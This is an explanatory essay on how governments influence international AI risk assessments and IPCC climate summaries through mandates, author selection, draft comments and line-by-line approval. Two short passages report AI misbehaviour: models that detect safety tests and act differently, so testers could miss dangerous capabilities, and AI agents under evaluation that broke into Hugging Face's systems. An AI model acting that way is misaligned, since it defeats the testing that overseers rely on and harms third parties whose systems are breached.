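# What Intergovernmental Approval Processes Allow International AI Risk Assessments to Say

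## What are international AI risk assessments, and where do governments come in?

An international AI risk assessment is a report for governments in which appointed experts judge what existing research shows about the capabilities and dangers of artificial intelligence. There are two main ones. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The other comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a group of 40 experts appointed by the UN General Assembly.

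Experts write both reports, but governments decided that the reports should exist, set limits on what they may cover, and had a say in who writes them or advises on them. Governments go further at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, where they negotiate the summary of each assessment sentence by sentence. All of these powers can affect what a finished report includes and leaves out.

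### What an assessment report is

An assessment starts from other people's research. When the countries at Bletchley agreed to support a report, the UK government promised in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) that the report would "summarise the best of existing research" and produce no new material. The IPCC (2024) likewise conducts no research of its own. The experts add judgements about how strong the evidence is and how far specialists agree. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the rulebook for the first AI report, requires authors to state clearly where experts agree and to explain where and why they disagree.

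Assessment and research overlap somewhat. For the second International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on new forecasting work by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Forecasting Research Institute to give policymakers more specific scenarios and forecasts.

An assessment also differs from a policy recommendation. For example, a research team might study whether a particular AI model behaves differently when it detects one of the safety tests that companies run before release. Bengio and colleagues assessed the wider research and concluded that models now distinguish tests from real use more often than before, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. A recommendation would go further and tell governments what to do, for instance to make outside testing compulsory. Neither the AI reports nor the climate ones do this. The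 usual formula, "policy-relevant" but not "prescriptive", still lets authors describe the available responses and say how well each one works. The last of the three main chapters in the 2026 report, about 50 pages long, deals with managing risks.

A summit declaration is another kind of document, which governments negotiate and agree to in their own names. It records what they are willing to say together, whatever the state of the evidence. According to the chair's statement from the UK government (2023), countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November and agreed to support an independent report the following day. That report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

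### The two AI assessments so far

As host of the summit, the UK commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, to chair the International AI Safety Report. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Bengio's team published an interim report in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul. The team published the first full report on 29 January 2025 (UK government, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025) and presented it at the Paris summit the next month.

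A yearly report soon proved too slow for the field, so the team issued two shorter "Key Updates" in October and November 2025. In *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, published by the Australian news agency AAP, Bengio described the first as a bridge to the next full edition. He introduced the second, which covered risk management and technical safeguards, in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

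The second full report came out in February 2026, shortly before a summit in India. More than 100 experts contributed to it. It is narrower than the first, covering only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and leaving out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. The authors narrowed it partly to complement the UN Panel, which they expected to take up broader concerns. By early December 2026, no third edition or further update had appeared.

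The General Assembly created the UN Panel on 26 August 2025, by consensus according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. In the Assembly, consensus means that no member state called for a vote. An open call brought in more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Assembly appointed the 40 members in February 2026, and in March they elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate and journalist from the Philippines, as Co-Chairs.

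On 1 July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report. The report covers seven domains, including the economy, human rights, child safety and the environment. The Panel presented it days later in Geneva at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum for governments and other interested parties. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

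The Panel has issued shorter papers since July. It published its first thematic brief on 21 September and announced it in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief concerns an incident that summer in which AI agents being evaluated at the company OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 20 November, the UN staff network UNIN listed another brief in *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. It covers the skills, data and institutions that countries need to benefit from AI.

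Bengio chairs one assessment and co-chairs the other, so any agreement between the two is somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups.

### The climate comparison

Most of what scholars know about governments and assessments comes from the IPCC. Two UN agencies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, set it up in 1988, and it now has 195 member governments. Hundreds of scientists volunteer as authors, and thousands more review the drafts. The IPCC has completed six full assessments and began work on a seventh in July 2023. In *Reports*, a book chapter on how the IPCC produces its assessments, Livingston notes that the volume on physical science alone grew from about 400 pages in 1990 to more than 1,500 in 2021. The Summary for Policymakers, the short version that governments approve, is about 30 pages. Other bodies have copied the model,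 notably the one that assesses biodiversity. The UK government also named the IPCC as an inspiration when it announced the principles for the AI report in February 2024, although those principles left out government approval of the text. IPCC authors rely mainly on peer-reviewed journals, whereas the AI principles allow for good sources that have not been peer-reviewed, because the field moves so fast.

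### Five points at which governments can act

Governments want assessments that take account of political realities, but scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described this tension in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Each assessment body handles this tension through its procedures, which can involve governments at five points: the mandate, the choice of people, comments on drafts, approval of the text, and endorsement of the result. The first four can work as filters, where someone can rule a claim out, leave it undrafted, reword it or delete it.

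The mandate is the decision by governments that creates an assessment and sets what it may cover. The UN General Assembly, in *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), restricted the UN Panel to the non-military domain, so military uses of AI were excluded before the Panel had any members.

Mandates can add claims to an assessment as well as exclude them. Livingston recounts how, in 2015, the governments that concluded the Paris Agreement asked the IPCC for a special report on global warming of 1.5 °C. The request surprised scientists, because IPCC experts had been saying that they had too little information to compare the effects of 1.5 °C and 2 °C. The IPCC called on researchers to do new studies and set a deadline for publishing them. Some findings in the report, which appeared in 2018, exist because governments requested it.

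A mandate can also come up for renewal. The General Assembly may decide at a review whether to continue the UN Panel's terms of reference. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates that review to September 2027, four months after the Panel is due to present its next annual report in New York. The review gives governments some leverage over the Panel but no power over the wording of its reports.

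Governments' control over who works on an assessment varies. The General Assembly appoints every member of the UN Panel from a list that the Secretary-General recommends. IPCC member governments elect the Bureau, the group of scientists who guide the work, and propose candidates for the author teams. For the International AI Safety Report, the Chair chooses the writers, while governments and international organisations nominate the experts who form the Expert Advisory Panel. Only some nominees hold government posts. In the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice, Canada's nominee is its Chief Science Advisor and Brazil's is a professor at the University of São Paulo.

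*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) records that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one person. The 29 include New Zealand, which is not on the Bletchley list, but not the United States, which was at Bletchley in 2023. The report came out anyway, so a government that stays away gives up its chance to comment but cannot delay publication.

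Commenting on a draft gives governments limited power, because someone else decides what to do with the comments. IPCC governments comment on the second draft of a report and then again on its summary. The nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel read drafts of the AI report and give what Bengio and colleagues call "technical feedback only", and the Chair makes the final decision. The resolution that created the UN Panel does not provide for governments to see drafts. The Co-Chairs update the General Assembly up to twice a year and hear its views, which could influence the Panel's priorities but gives governments much less control than editing would.

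Approval is the strongest of the five powers, and only the IPCC gives it to governments. In line-by-line approval, delegates and authors agree on every sentence of the Summary for Policymakers before publication. Governments accept the long chapters behind the summary, which, according to the IPCC, means they agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced without discussing each sentence.

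The IPCC uses "endorsement" as a general word for these formal steps. Here it has the looser meaning of a government's public association with a report, which may involve no power over the text. Ministers from the UK and India wrote forewords to the 2026 AI report. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) page presents it to Australian readers and names the country's nominee. Nominees are also responsible for promoting the findings in their own countries. These activities affect how much attention a report gets, but they happen too late to change its text.

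| Point of influence | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving the mandate | Yes; governments also approve each report's outline | Yes, at Bletchley; the Chair decides the scope of the report within that | Yes, by General Assembly resolution |
| Choosing people | In part: they elect the Bureau and propose authors | In part: the UK commissioned the Chair, and governments nominate advisers | Yes: the Assembly appoints all 40 members |
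| Commenting on drafts | Yes | Through nominees | No formal step |
| Approving text | Yes, line by line for the summary | No | No |
| Endorsing the result | Yes, formally | Optional, for example in forewords | No formal step; governments hear the report at the Global Dialogue |

No government approves either AI report line by line, and no group of governments votes on the finished text. The UK government made a broader claim on its page for the 2025 report, that there was "no industry or government influence over the content". This is right if influence means control over wording, but it is too strong in the ordinary sense of the word, since governments chose the subject, one government picked the Chair and supplies most of the secretariat, and nominees commented on the drafts. The UN Panel makes the narrower claim that its findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", and the resolution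 supports this. So if either AI report omits a subject, it is not because delegates struck it out in a closing negotiation. The mandate may have excluded it, the people chosen may not have thought of it or wanted it, a comment may have persuaded the authors to drop it, or the authors may have found the evidence too thin.

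## How does line-by-line approval work, and what does it change?

Governments have negotiated the wording of IPCC summaries since 1990. Approval usually makes a summary longer, because delegates ask for explanations, examples and caveats, which the authors then add. Large deletions are less common, and the best-known ones removed material on subjects on which the same governments were negotiating a treaty.

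People who know the process disagree about how political it is. John Houghton, a former co-chair of the IPCC's work on physical science, said that nobody had altered a summary "for political or ideological reasons". De Pryck and Hulme (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, quote him but also describe research that treats approval sessions as negotiations, with much compromise and some bargaining.

### Before the plenary

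The IPCC has three working groups, which cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts and how to adapt to them, and mitigation (reducing emissions). Two co-chairs lead each group. Each group writes a long report with its own Summary for Policymakers, and the cycle ends with a synthesis report that has its own summary. Governments approve all of these summaries line by line.

The process starts with a scoping meeting of government representatives, academics and observer organisations, after which governments approve an outline of chapter titles and bullet points. The outline leaves authors plenty of room, but governments already argue about wording at this stage. According to De Pryck and Hulme, some have opposed the terms "fossil fuel" and "nationally determined contributions", the formal name for countries' climate pledges.

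Next, governments nominate authors and the IPCC selects them. Hughes's *The Politics of Approval* found that 14 countries supplied 60% of the authors who wrote the summaries in the fifth and sixth assessments, and that the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom alone supplied 34%.

Drafts are reviewed first by experts, then by experts and governments, and finally by governments alone. Meanwhile, about fifty people draft the summary. For *Inside the IPCC* (2024), O'Reilly, Vardy and De Pryck followed this work through the sixth assessment, attending twelve authors' meetings and conducting more than 200 interviews. The IPCC had not let researchers observe such meetings before.

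They found that drafters were already thinking about what would survive approval. The mitigation group, for example, had prepared a figure on how feasible various ways of cutting emissions were. It removed the figure from the summary before the session began, partly because government reviewers had responded with hostility. The research was also fairly new to the IPCC, and the co-chairs did not feel strongly about the figure. Still, comparing only the draft that enters the plenary with the text that leaves it will miss some of governments' influence.

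The drafters have roughly two weeks to deal with the last written comments, and the co-chairs then decide when to release the revised draft. Releasing it early gives delegations time to build detailed objections, but if it comes out late, the session may open with complaints that nobody has had time to read it. Hughes reports that delegates often receive the text a day before the session, and sometimes only an hour before.

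### In the plenary

An IPCC approval session is supposed to last about a week. Delegations sit in alphabetical order, and the experts who wrote the passage under discussion join the chair on the podium. Staff project the text on a large screen and colour each sentence yellow during discussion, green after approval, and purple when the chair has "parked" it for later. Delegates raise objections, the experts explain the evidence, and the chair presses for concrete wording. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak any more. Consensus therefore means that objections have stopped, and one persistent government can delay a sentence that everyone else accepts.

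Delegates who want to change a sentence have to argue that it is unclear, inaccurate, unbalanced, irrelevant to policy or too prescriptive, and they need support from the report behind the summary. The authors judge whether a proposed change fits that report. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) contains many examples from the approval of the latest synthesis summary in Interlaken, Switzerland. Iran asked for a mention of natural causes of warming, and an author objected that their contribution is minimal. When observers and Ukraine wanted the summary to cover military emissions, the chair replied that the working groups had not assessed them.

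If delegates cannot agree on a sentence, the chair sends it to a smaller meeting, either a contact group or a huddle. A contact group meets in a side room and is chaired by two delegates, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. A huddle is less formal and may take place at the back of the hall or in a corridor. Delegates ask the authors what a term means, send photographs of new wording to their capitals and sometimes phone a minister for instructions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who worked on the 2014 mitigation summary, wrote that government representatives in these groups "worked to suppress text that might jeopardize their negotiating stances".

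Outsiders learn little about the small-group meetings. The Bulletin's 2023 report covers only the plenary, and Hughes notes that the Bulletin does not attribute remarks made in the small groups to named countries. In 2023 many paragraphs went to a contact group and the plenary then approved them "without further comment", so the public record does not show who changed them or why.

Participants say that the authors "hold the pen". According to De Pryck and Hulme, governments cannot change a statement against the authors' will without exposing the IPCC to severe criticism. But the authors have much less power to keep a sentence in. They can show that a new wording contradicts the chapters, but they cannot use the chapters to prove that a particular finding belongs in a 30-page summary. Approval is therefore more likely to leave a summary incomplete than to make it false.

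Authors and governments can both make threats when talks fail. John Broome, a philosopher who worked on the 2014 synthesis report, recalled that governments came close to deleting a paragraph on climate justice. The authors threatened to resign, the delegates became more cooperative, and the two sides reached agreement the next day. Governments can ask for a footnote recording their dissent, but few want to appear in one. In 1995 Saudi Arabia withdrew an objection when it would have been the only country named. If nobody gives way, the plenary can still finish by deleting the disputed passage, which becomes more tempting as time runs out.

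### Accepting the full report

Governments then accept the long report without negotiating its sentences. Although the summary is meant to follow from the report's chapters, the IPCC allows changes to the chapters after acceptance if they are needed for consistency with the summary, and it lists those changes in writing.

Synthesis reports go through an intermediate procedure called adoption, in which governments discuss the long text section by section. In 2023 Saudi Arabia asked to delete a sentence from the long text because it had already been cut from the summary. An author answered that it had been cut from the summary only to save space. Switzerland added that a summary must be based on the long text, which may contain things the summary does not.

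### What changes between draft and final text

Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016) made the first comprehensive study of these revisions in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*. For each of the eight summaries from the IPCC's fourth and fifth assessments, completed in 2007 and 2014, they compared the draft that governments received for final review with the published version. They counted words, figures and tables, and matched paragraphs to see which had grown, shrunk or disappeared.

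All eight summaries grew by 17% to 53%. The average length rose from 5,572 to 7,270 words in the fourth assessment and from 8,309 to 10,518 in the fifth.

For the 2014 summary on impacts, the team also had the draft that the authors prepared after reading governments' written comments, so it could separate the authors' revisions from the plenary's. The authors made 598 of the 886 revisions before the session opened. The plenary made the other 288, which accounted for nearly half of the added length.

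The team also labelled each revision with up to two purposes from a list of eleven. Clarity and scientific rigour fell from 38% of the purposes before the plenary to 23% during it, while policy relevance rose from 6% to 15% and making examples and concepts more comprehensive rose from 8% to 15%. Much of what delegates obtained during the plenary was extra material that they considered useful.

Even politically sensitive passages mostly grew. Mach and colleagues give word counts for several of them in the fifth assessment:

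| Passage | Summary | Words in review draft | Words in final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed temperature increase | Physical science | 132 | 217 |
| The apparent "hiatus" in warming | Physical science | 54 | 128 |
| Cumulative emissions | Physical science | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | Impacts | 113 | 259 |
| Box on Article 2 of the climate convention | Impacts | 445 | 593 |
| Box on Article 2 of the climate convention | Synthesis | 156 | 0 |
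| International cooperation | Mitigation | 677 | 233 |

The passage on cumulative emissions in the IPCC's 2013 summary nearly doubled in length despite strong opposition from countries including China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil. It concerned the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit while keeping warming below a given level. According to *Changing climate change*, a study of how this idea passed through the IPCC, the passage was reportedly the last part of the summary to be approved. The summary's authors had seen signs of this resistance in review comments and rumours, and had prepared for it.

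Article 2 of the UN climate convention states the convention's aim of preventing dangerous interference with the climate. In the same assessment, one session approved a box on Article 2 after long discussion, and another session deleted a different box on it. So the sensitivity of a subject does not alone determine the outcome. Mach and colleagues also point to the mood of the session and the skill of its chair.

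In six of the eight summaries, authors and governments deleted between 7 and 17 words for every 100 they added. They deleted 47 per 100 in the 2007 summary on impacts and 33 in the 2014 summary on mitigation. Both of these summaries came out of unusually tense sessions. Mach and colleagues leave open whether the tension caused the deletions or whether heavy rewriting beforehand had annoyed the delegates.

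Chris Field, one of the study's four authors, had co-chaired the group that produced the impacts summary, and he called the approval process "a little jewel" in Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?*. His role and favorable view do not affect the word counts, but they could affect the list of purposes, since one person may classify a change as better balance where another sees a weaker claim. Gabriel Chan, who worked on the 2014 mitigation report, told the same outlet that the study lacked an important test of how well the final summaries represent the full reports.

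A summary can also get longer as its claims are softened, because every caveat adds words. Hughes reports that the 2022 mitigation summary grew from 31 to 53 pages during approval, while O'Reilly and colleagues put the growth at one third. One of their interviewees complained that governments "got us to add so many qualifiers".

A word count also misses word substitutions. *Prolepsis and Rendering Futures in Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change Reports* retells the climate scientist Michael Mann's account of a 1995 argument over whether to call human influence on the climate "appreciable". Delegates from major oil-exporting countries objected to the word, and after two days the session settled on "discernible", which means only that scientists can detect the influence, not that it is large.

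Some recent evidence suggests that summaries approved line by line are not always milder than the science. *Divergence in Climate Change Communication* (Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa, 2026) used language models to compare claims in the policymaker summaries with matching claims in the technical summaries, which governments do not approve line by line. The policymaker summaries leaned towards the more severe end of the scientific ranges but stayed within them. The shift was modest, at between 4% and 13% of the largest possible on the scale, depending on the assessment, according to Pielke's *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*

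That comparison doesn't separate the authors' drafting from the governments' review, so the authors may have chosen the higher numbers before any delegate saw the text. It also measures how severe the claims are, but a summary can stress the upper end of a range for sea level rise and still be vague about which countries or industries are responsible.

### The figures deleted in 2014

The best-documented deletion is of figures in the draft mitigation summary of April 2014 that grouped countries by income or region and showed each group's greenhouse gas emissions. Under the Kyoto Protocol, an earlier climate treaty, developed countries had taken the lead on emission cuts with numerical targets. By 2014 governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement. Developed countries wanted to reconsider the old division between developed and developing countries along the lines of income,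 while some developing countries with fast-growing economies and emissions wanted to keep it.

The dispute had begun years earlier, when governments discussed the outline. It continued in the written comments on the draft, which Hughes has examined. One comment, which she matches to the position of developed countries, objected to a statement that those countries bore much of the responsibility for climate change because of their past emissions. It cited an estimate that developing countries had produced 48% of all emissions between 1850 and 2010. China complained that the draft highlighted the years from 2000 to 2010 and neglected long-term trends and emissions per person. Both sides were partly arguing about presentation, since which countries look responsible depends on the starting date and on whether emissions are divided by population.

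A contact group met over three days and failed to agree. The plenary then deleted the figures, the related paragraphs and the references to the matching parts of the full report. Hughes counts four deleted figures, while Mach and colleagues count three, plus ten panels from within figures. The countries that opposed the income groups said openly that they feared policymakers would use the summary in the treaty negotiations.

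The section on international cooperation lost two thirds of its words in the same session, after delegates and authors worked through the final night without finding a compromise. Stavins, who had drafted it, sent a letter of complaint to the IPCC's leadership and later published the letter on his blog with the deleted text. He told Inside Climate News that people were being asked to approve statements about matters they were still negotiating, which "may just have been an impossible task".

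Several participants took the argument to the journal *Science*, where they published the deleted figures, but they disagreed about the remedy. One complaint was that the document had become a summary by policymakers rather than for them. David Victor and two co-authors wanted to draw more attention to the chapters and technical summaries, where governments have less influence over the language. Dubash, Fleurbaey and Kartha described the grouping of countries as perhaps the most contentious issue of all. Mach and colleagues report that the three wanted authors and governments to work together more closely, rather than to insulate the summary from politics.

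Victor's remedy would help readers willing to open a report of more than a thousand pages. Under the alternative, authors would have to foresee how governments will read a figure and present the data in a way that governments could approve. That might have saved some of the 2014 material, but it could also encourage authors to drop difficult subjects in advance.

The deleted findings remained available in the full report and in *Science*, but Hughes considers the authors' protest largely symbolic. Governments had kept the findings out of the one document they all approve, so no negotiator could present them as something every government had already agreed to.

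### Two sentences in March 2023

EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC* quotes the journalist Ajit Niranjan, who wrote that at the 2023 session Finland tried to include a line calling fossil fuels the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia pushed back and the line was left out of the summary.

The Bulletin's record differs slightly. On the Saturday evening, the plenary was discussing a paragraph about the falling cost of clean energy. Denmark, supported by Norway and Germany, asked to add that solar and wind electricity "is now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions". During this exchange, Finland remarked that fossil fuels are the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia strongly opposed Denmark's sentence. The record does not show Finland proposing a sentence of its own, although Finland may have done so in the contact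 group earlier that day.

The authors then proposed a different comparison: in some regions and sectors, it may be more expensive to keep "emission-intensive systems" than to switch to "low emission systems". India, supported by Brazil, said this favoured developed countries because it left out feasibility. Finland and Denmark still wanted a clear message that solar and wind power had become cheaper and were widely available. The plenary approved the authors' version.

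Both sentences are about cost, but the second is much weaker. It replaces solar power and wind with "low emission systems", and fossil fuels with "emission-intensive systems". "Is now cheaper" became "may be more expensive", and "many regions" became "some regions and sectors". Someone who read only the final text could easily conclude that the evidence on prices was uncertain.

Part of Denmark's message was kept in a later paragraph on energy systems, where the authors agreed to add wording from the mitigation report on the affordability and availability of renewable energy, despite objections from South Africa and Saudi Arabia. A reader who checked only the paragraph on costs would overestimate how much was lost.

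The draft of the other sentence stated that projected carbon dioxide emissions from existing and planned fossil fuel infrastructure would exceed the remaining carbon budget for 1.5 °C. Saudi Arabia asked to specify that this applied to infrastructure "without additional abatement", meaning without further measures such as capturing the carbon dioxide. The authors accepted this. The qualification is accurate, but it narrows the statement to infrastructure that nobody has modified. Saudi Arabia had taken a similar approach in 2022. Hughes counts seven recorded attempts that year to insert the word "unabated" into the mitigation summary.

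When the sentence came back on Sunday, it no longer included a comparison with the carbon budget for 2 °C. Luxembourg and Germany asked why, and China also opposed the deletion. The authors replied that the comparison would need a further statement. The United States and India, supported by Saudi Arabia, called for the meeting to move on, and the plenary approved the shorter version. The countries that wanted to keep the comparison included some that usually disagree, and lack of time probably mattered more than any one government's objection.

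It also matters whether something is in the draft before approval begins, which gives the drafting team's decisions a great deal of weight. France proposed adding a figure that traced the path from emissions to warming, and 15 other governments spoke in favour, but Saudi Arabia, India and China opposed it and the figure stayed out. When India alone asked to delete a sentence stating that carbon dioxide concentrations were higher than at any time in at least two million years, 19 governments objected and the sentence passed unchanged.

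### Who has the staff and stamina

Every member government has an equal say in principle, but O'Reilly and colleagues found that about three dozen countries dominated the discussions in the sixth assessment. Hughes reached a similar number by counting mentions in the Bulletin's reports on that assessment's three working group summaries. The European Union and its members made 24% of the recorded interventions, India 15%, Saudi Arabia 11% and the United States 9%.

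Staff numbers explain some of this. Of 177 countries that attended at least one of the synthesis approvals Hughes studied, 104 were represented by a single delegate, who cannot sit in two contact groups at once. Delegates also need to know what the chapters contain. In an IPCC survey, six of the 19 developing and transition countries that replied (about 32%) had not carried out a government review of any text from two successive assessments, compared with 12.5% of developed countries.

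Large delegations do not always have the most influence. Japan sent 15 people on average to synthesis approvals but intervened much less in the sixth assessment than India, whose delegations averaged under three. Experience can make up for a small delegation. David Warrilow attended for the United Kingdom from 1995 to 2016, and chairs often asked him to run contact groups because he knew both the science and the politics. Mohammad Al Sabban, who led Saudi Arabia's delegation in the early assessments, was his country's chief climate negotiator for more than twenty years. He had a reputation for slowing sessions down, and his delegation sometimes missed a huddle and then reopened in plenary what others had settled in the huddle.

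Smaller countries can gain influence by working together or bringing in outside experts. Saint Kitts and Nevis sent four delegates to the last synthesis approval, three of them from the research institute Climate Analytics. Saint Kitts and Nevis, Saint Lucia, and Trinidad and Tobago together made 6% of the recorded interventions on the working group summaries, twice China's share.

Delegates who can stay for the final hours have an advantage. The 2023 session ended 49 hours late. By Saturday night many delegates from developing countries had left to catch flights they could not change, and by Sunday nobody from Africa was in the room. Brazil's delegate said that South America would have no one there either once he left.

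The remaining delegates tried to limit the effects of these absences. When the authors proposed wording that would have removed small island states from a list of vulnerable regions, Norway and others objected that many of those states' delegates were no longer there to respond. The delegates also agreed informally to leave the text alone unless a change was absolutely necessary. This protected absent governments from new amendments, but they still could not request any of their own.

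### What governments get in return

Supporters of approval argue that it gives governments ownership of the findings. Rajendra Pachauri, then the IPCC's chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had approved the latest report and therefore had "full ownership of its contents". A government that has agreed to a sentence should find it harder to dispute the same point in treaty negotiations. Campaign groups have also begun to use the approved summaries as evidence in climate lawsuits. The full chapters are more detailed but have less political standing.

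Much of the support for this argument comes from people who led the process, and governments have not always treated the reports they approved as their own. In 2018 the United States approved the summary on 1.5 °C of warming but had the meeting report record that this "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement of all of the findings". Later that year, at the UN climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in refusing to "welcome" the report. Approval had committed these governments to the document's wording, but not to acting on it or even praising it.

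De Pryck and Hulme also warn that if governments remove whatever could embarrass them in negotiations, the agreed text may be least useful on the questions that divide them most. Unanimous approval can give authority to a broad finding, such as that humans are causing global warming, but a comparison between countries may never reach the summary.

### Disputes carried into the seventh assessment

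When the seventh assessment began, four months after the Interlaken session, several complaints about approval were unresolved. At Interlaken, Brazil and Mexico had proposed longer meetings or funding for a second delegate from each developing country. India said that the IPCC should not sacrifice "inclusivity in the pursuit of accuracy", and asked for more attention to solutions and for evidence instead of narrative. Canada wanted authors to draw on Indigenous knowledge from the start of the new cycle.

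By contrast, the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Australia called on delegates to trust the authors more and approve text faster. The chair, Hoesung Lee, said no approval had ever finished on schedule, and asked governments to leave scientific content and editorial questions to the authors.

The proposals to allow more time and fund more delegates would let a wider range of governments amend the summary, and would probably make it even longer. Deferring more to authors would preserve more of the draft but favour the countries that supply most of the drafters. One veteran participant defended the slow pace, telling the Earth Negotiations Bulletin that the meetings may take so long because they are rigorous.

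## Why do experts soften claims when no government is in the room?

Experts who write assessments often weaken or leave out claims before any government sees them. Some value restraint or expect critics to call them alarmist. Others cannot agree with their co-authors and settle for claims everyone accepts. This can happen without an approval session, so it can affect the AI reports as well as the climate ones.

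A report can be too mild compared with what its authors believe or with what later happens. Researchers can more easily compare it with later events, but a forecast may turn out too low because nobody knew enough at the time, rather than because experts softened it.

### Predictions compared with outcomes

Critics of climate science have long accused researchers of exaggerating. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues checked this in *Climate change prediction* (2013) by gathering earlier studies that compared IPCC projections with later observations. The table gives their main examples.

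| Subject | IPCC projection | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sea level (2001 report) | Rise of less than 2 mm a year | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 |
| Temperature (2001 report) | A range of possible warming | 0.33 °C in the 16 years after 1990, in the upper part of the range |
| Arctic summer sea ice (2007 report) | Decline simulated by climate models | Much faster retreat than in any of those models |
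| Intense hurricanes (2007 report) | Further increase "likely" | Ten experts broadly agreed in 2010, in slightly weaker terms |
| Thawing permafrost | No allowance for the carbon it would release | Permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere |

The IPCC's first report, from 1990, predicted more warming than occurred, and its middle estimate of sea level rise was also too high. For the next three assessments, however, Brysse and colleagues found either no bias or underestimation. They called the tendency to underestimate "erring on the side of least drama".

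The rows of the table are not independent evidence. Sea level rose faster than expected partly because the ice sheets lost more ice than expected, and several of the earlier studies used much the same data. The permafrost row records an omission, not a failed forecast. Brysse and colleagues acknowledge that these examples are a small share of climate scientists' projections and that each underestimate may have several causes.

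### The West Antarctic ice sheet

If the West Antarctic ice sheet disintegrated, it could raise global sea level by 3 to 6 metres over a few centuries to a few thousand years. The IPCC's 2001 report judged that the ice sheet would stay stable until 2100. It also gave an upper limit for how fast the ice sheet could lose ice in the longer term, but stressed that this number was highly uncertain. The 2007 report gave no figure.

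O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, used interviews and IPCC documents to find out why. While experts were writing the 2007 report, new observations showed parts of the ice sheet changing much faster than the models had simulated. Some experts thought this might be a temporary fluctuation. Others decided they could no longer rely on the models to forecast a few decades ahead.

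Brysse and colleagues count at least four options that the authors then had:

- They could use the models anyway and explain the newly discovered faults.
- They could present several rough estimates from simpler methods and discuss how credible each one was. They considered this, but the research was only just emerging and had not yet been through peer review.
- They could calculate the parts they understood and call the result a probable lower limit. They considered this too.
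- They could calculate the parts they understood and leave out any future change in how fast the ice flowed.

They chose the last one. Their calculation covered the expansion of warming seawater, the melting of mountain glaciers and surface melting on the ice sheets, plus a small allowance for ice flow continuing at its recent rate. This gave a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100, which the summary's table described as a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flow". Elsewhere in the summary, they warned that faster flow could increase the rise and that there was "no consensus" on how much.

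According to O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer, many readers paid more attention to the numbers than to this warning. The upper figure of 0.59 metres excluded a process that could push the sea well above it, yet it looks like a worst case. Soon after the report came out, individual scientists published estimates of up to two metres.

O'Reilly (2009), in *Assessing Assessments*, noted that many of those involved called the authors brave for leaving the ice sheets out, while others considered it a serious error. Several authors told interviewers that the omission was the best judgement they could make with the information they had, and nobody mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. The climate scientist Judith Curry (2012), in *On the rapid disintegration of projections*, saw no misconduct either. She would have published the full range of plausible scenarios, including back-of-the-envelope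 ones, and thought that leaving West Antarctica out did little to help policymakers.

The authors gave the new data as their main reason. O'Reilly also cites who was on the writing teams and how they worked together, how the IPCC rearranged its chapters between reports, and how the authors calculated uncertainty. Other teams in the same assessment did publish wide ranges. The group on impacts gave a wide range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution and stated its confidence in that range. The authors showed the whole spread of plausible values for climate sensitivity, the amount of warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause.

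So the IPCC's rules didn't force its authors to leave the estimate out, and admitting ignorance was defensible. But they presented their range poorly. If they had called it a probable lower limit, readers would have had the same numbers without mistaking 0.59 metres for the maximum.

Questioning experts one at a time can show whether a group's text is milder than its members' views. Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) used this method in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* to estimate how much all the ice sheets together would add to sea level. For a world 2 °C warmer, the experts' combined judgement was a median of 26 cm by 2100, with a 5% chance of more than 81 cm. For 5 °C, the figures were 51 cm and 178 cm. The magazine Resources reports that the medians were higher, and the upper ends more uncertain, than in the IPCC's fifth assessment.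 But that assessment was several years older, so some of the difference may come from newer research.

More recent work has also challenged an IPCC projection as too severe. Researchers at Dartmouth College found that Thwaites, a large West Antarctic glacier, is highly unlikely to collapse rapidly this century. Dartmouth's announcement, which SciTechDaily ran as *Rethinking the "Doomsday Glacier"* (2024), presents the finding as a challenge to that projection.

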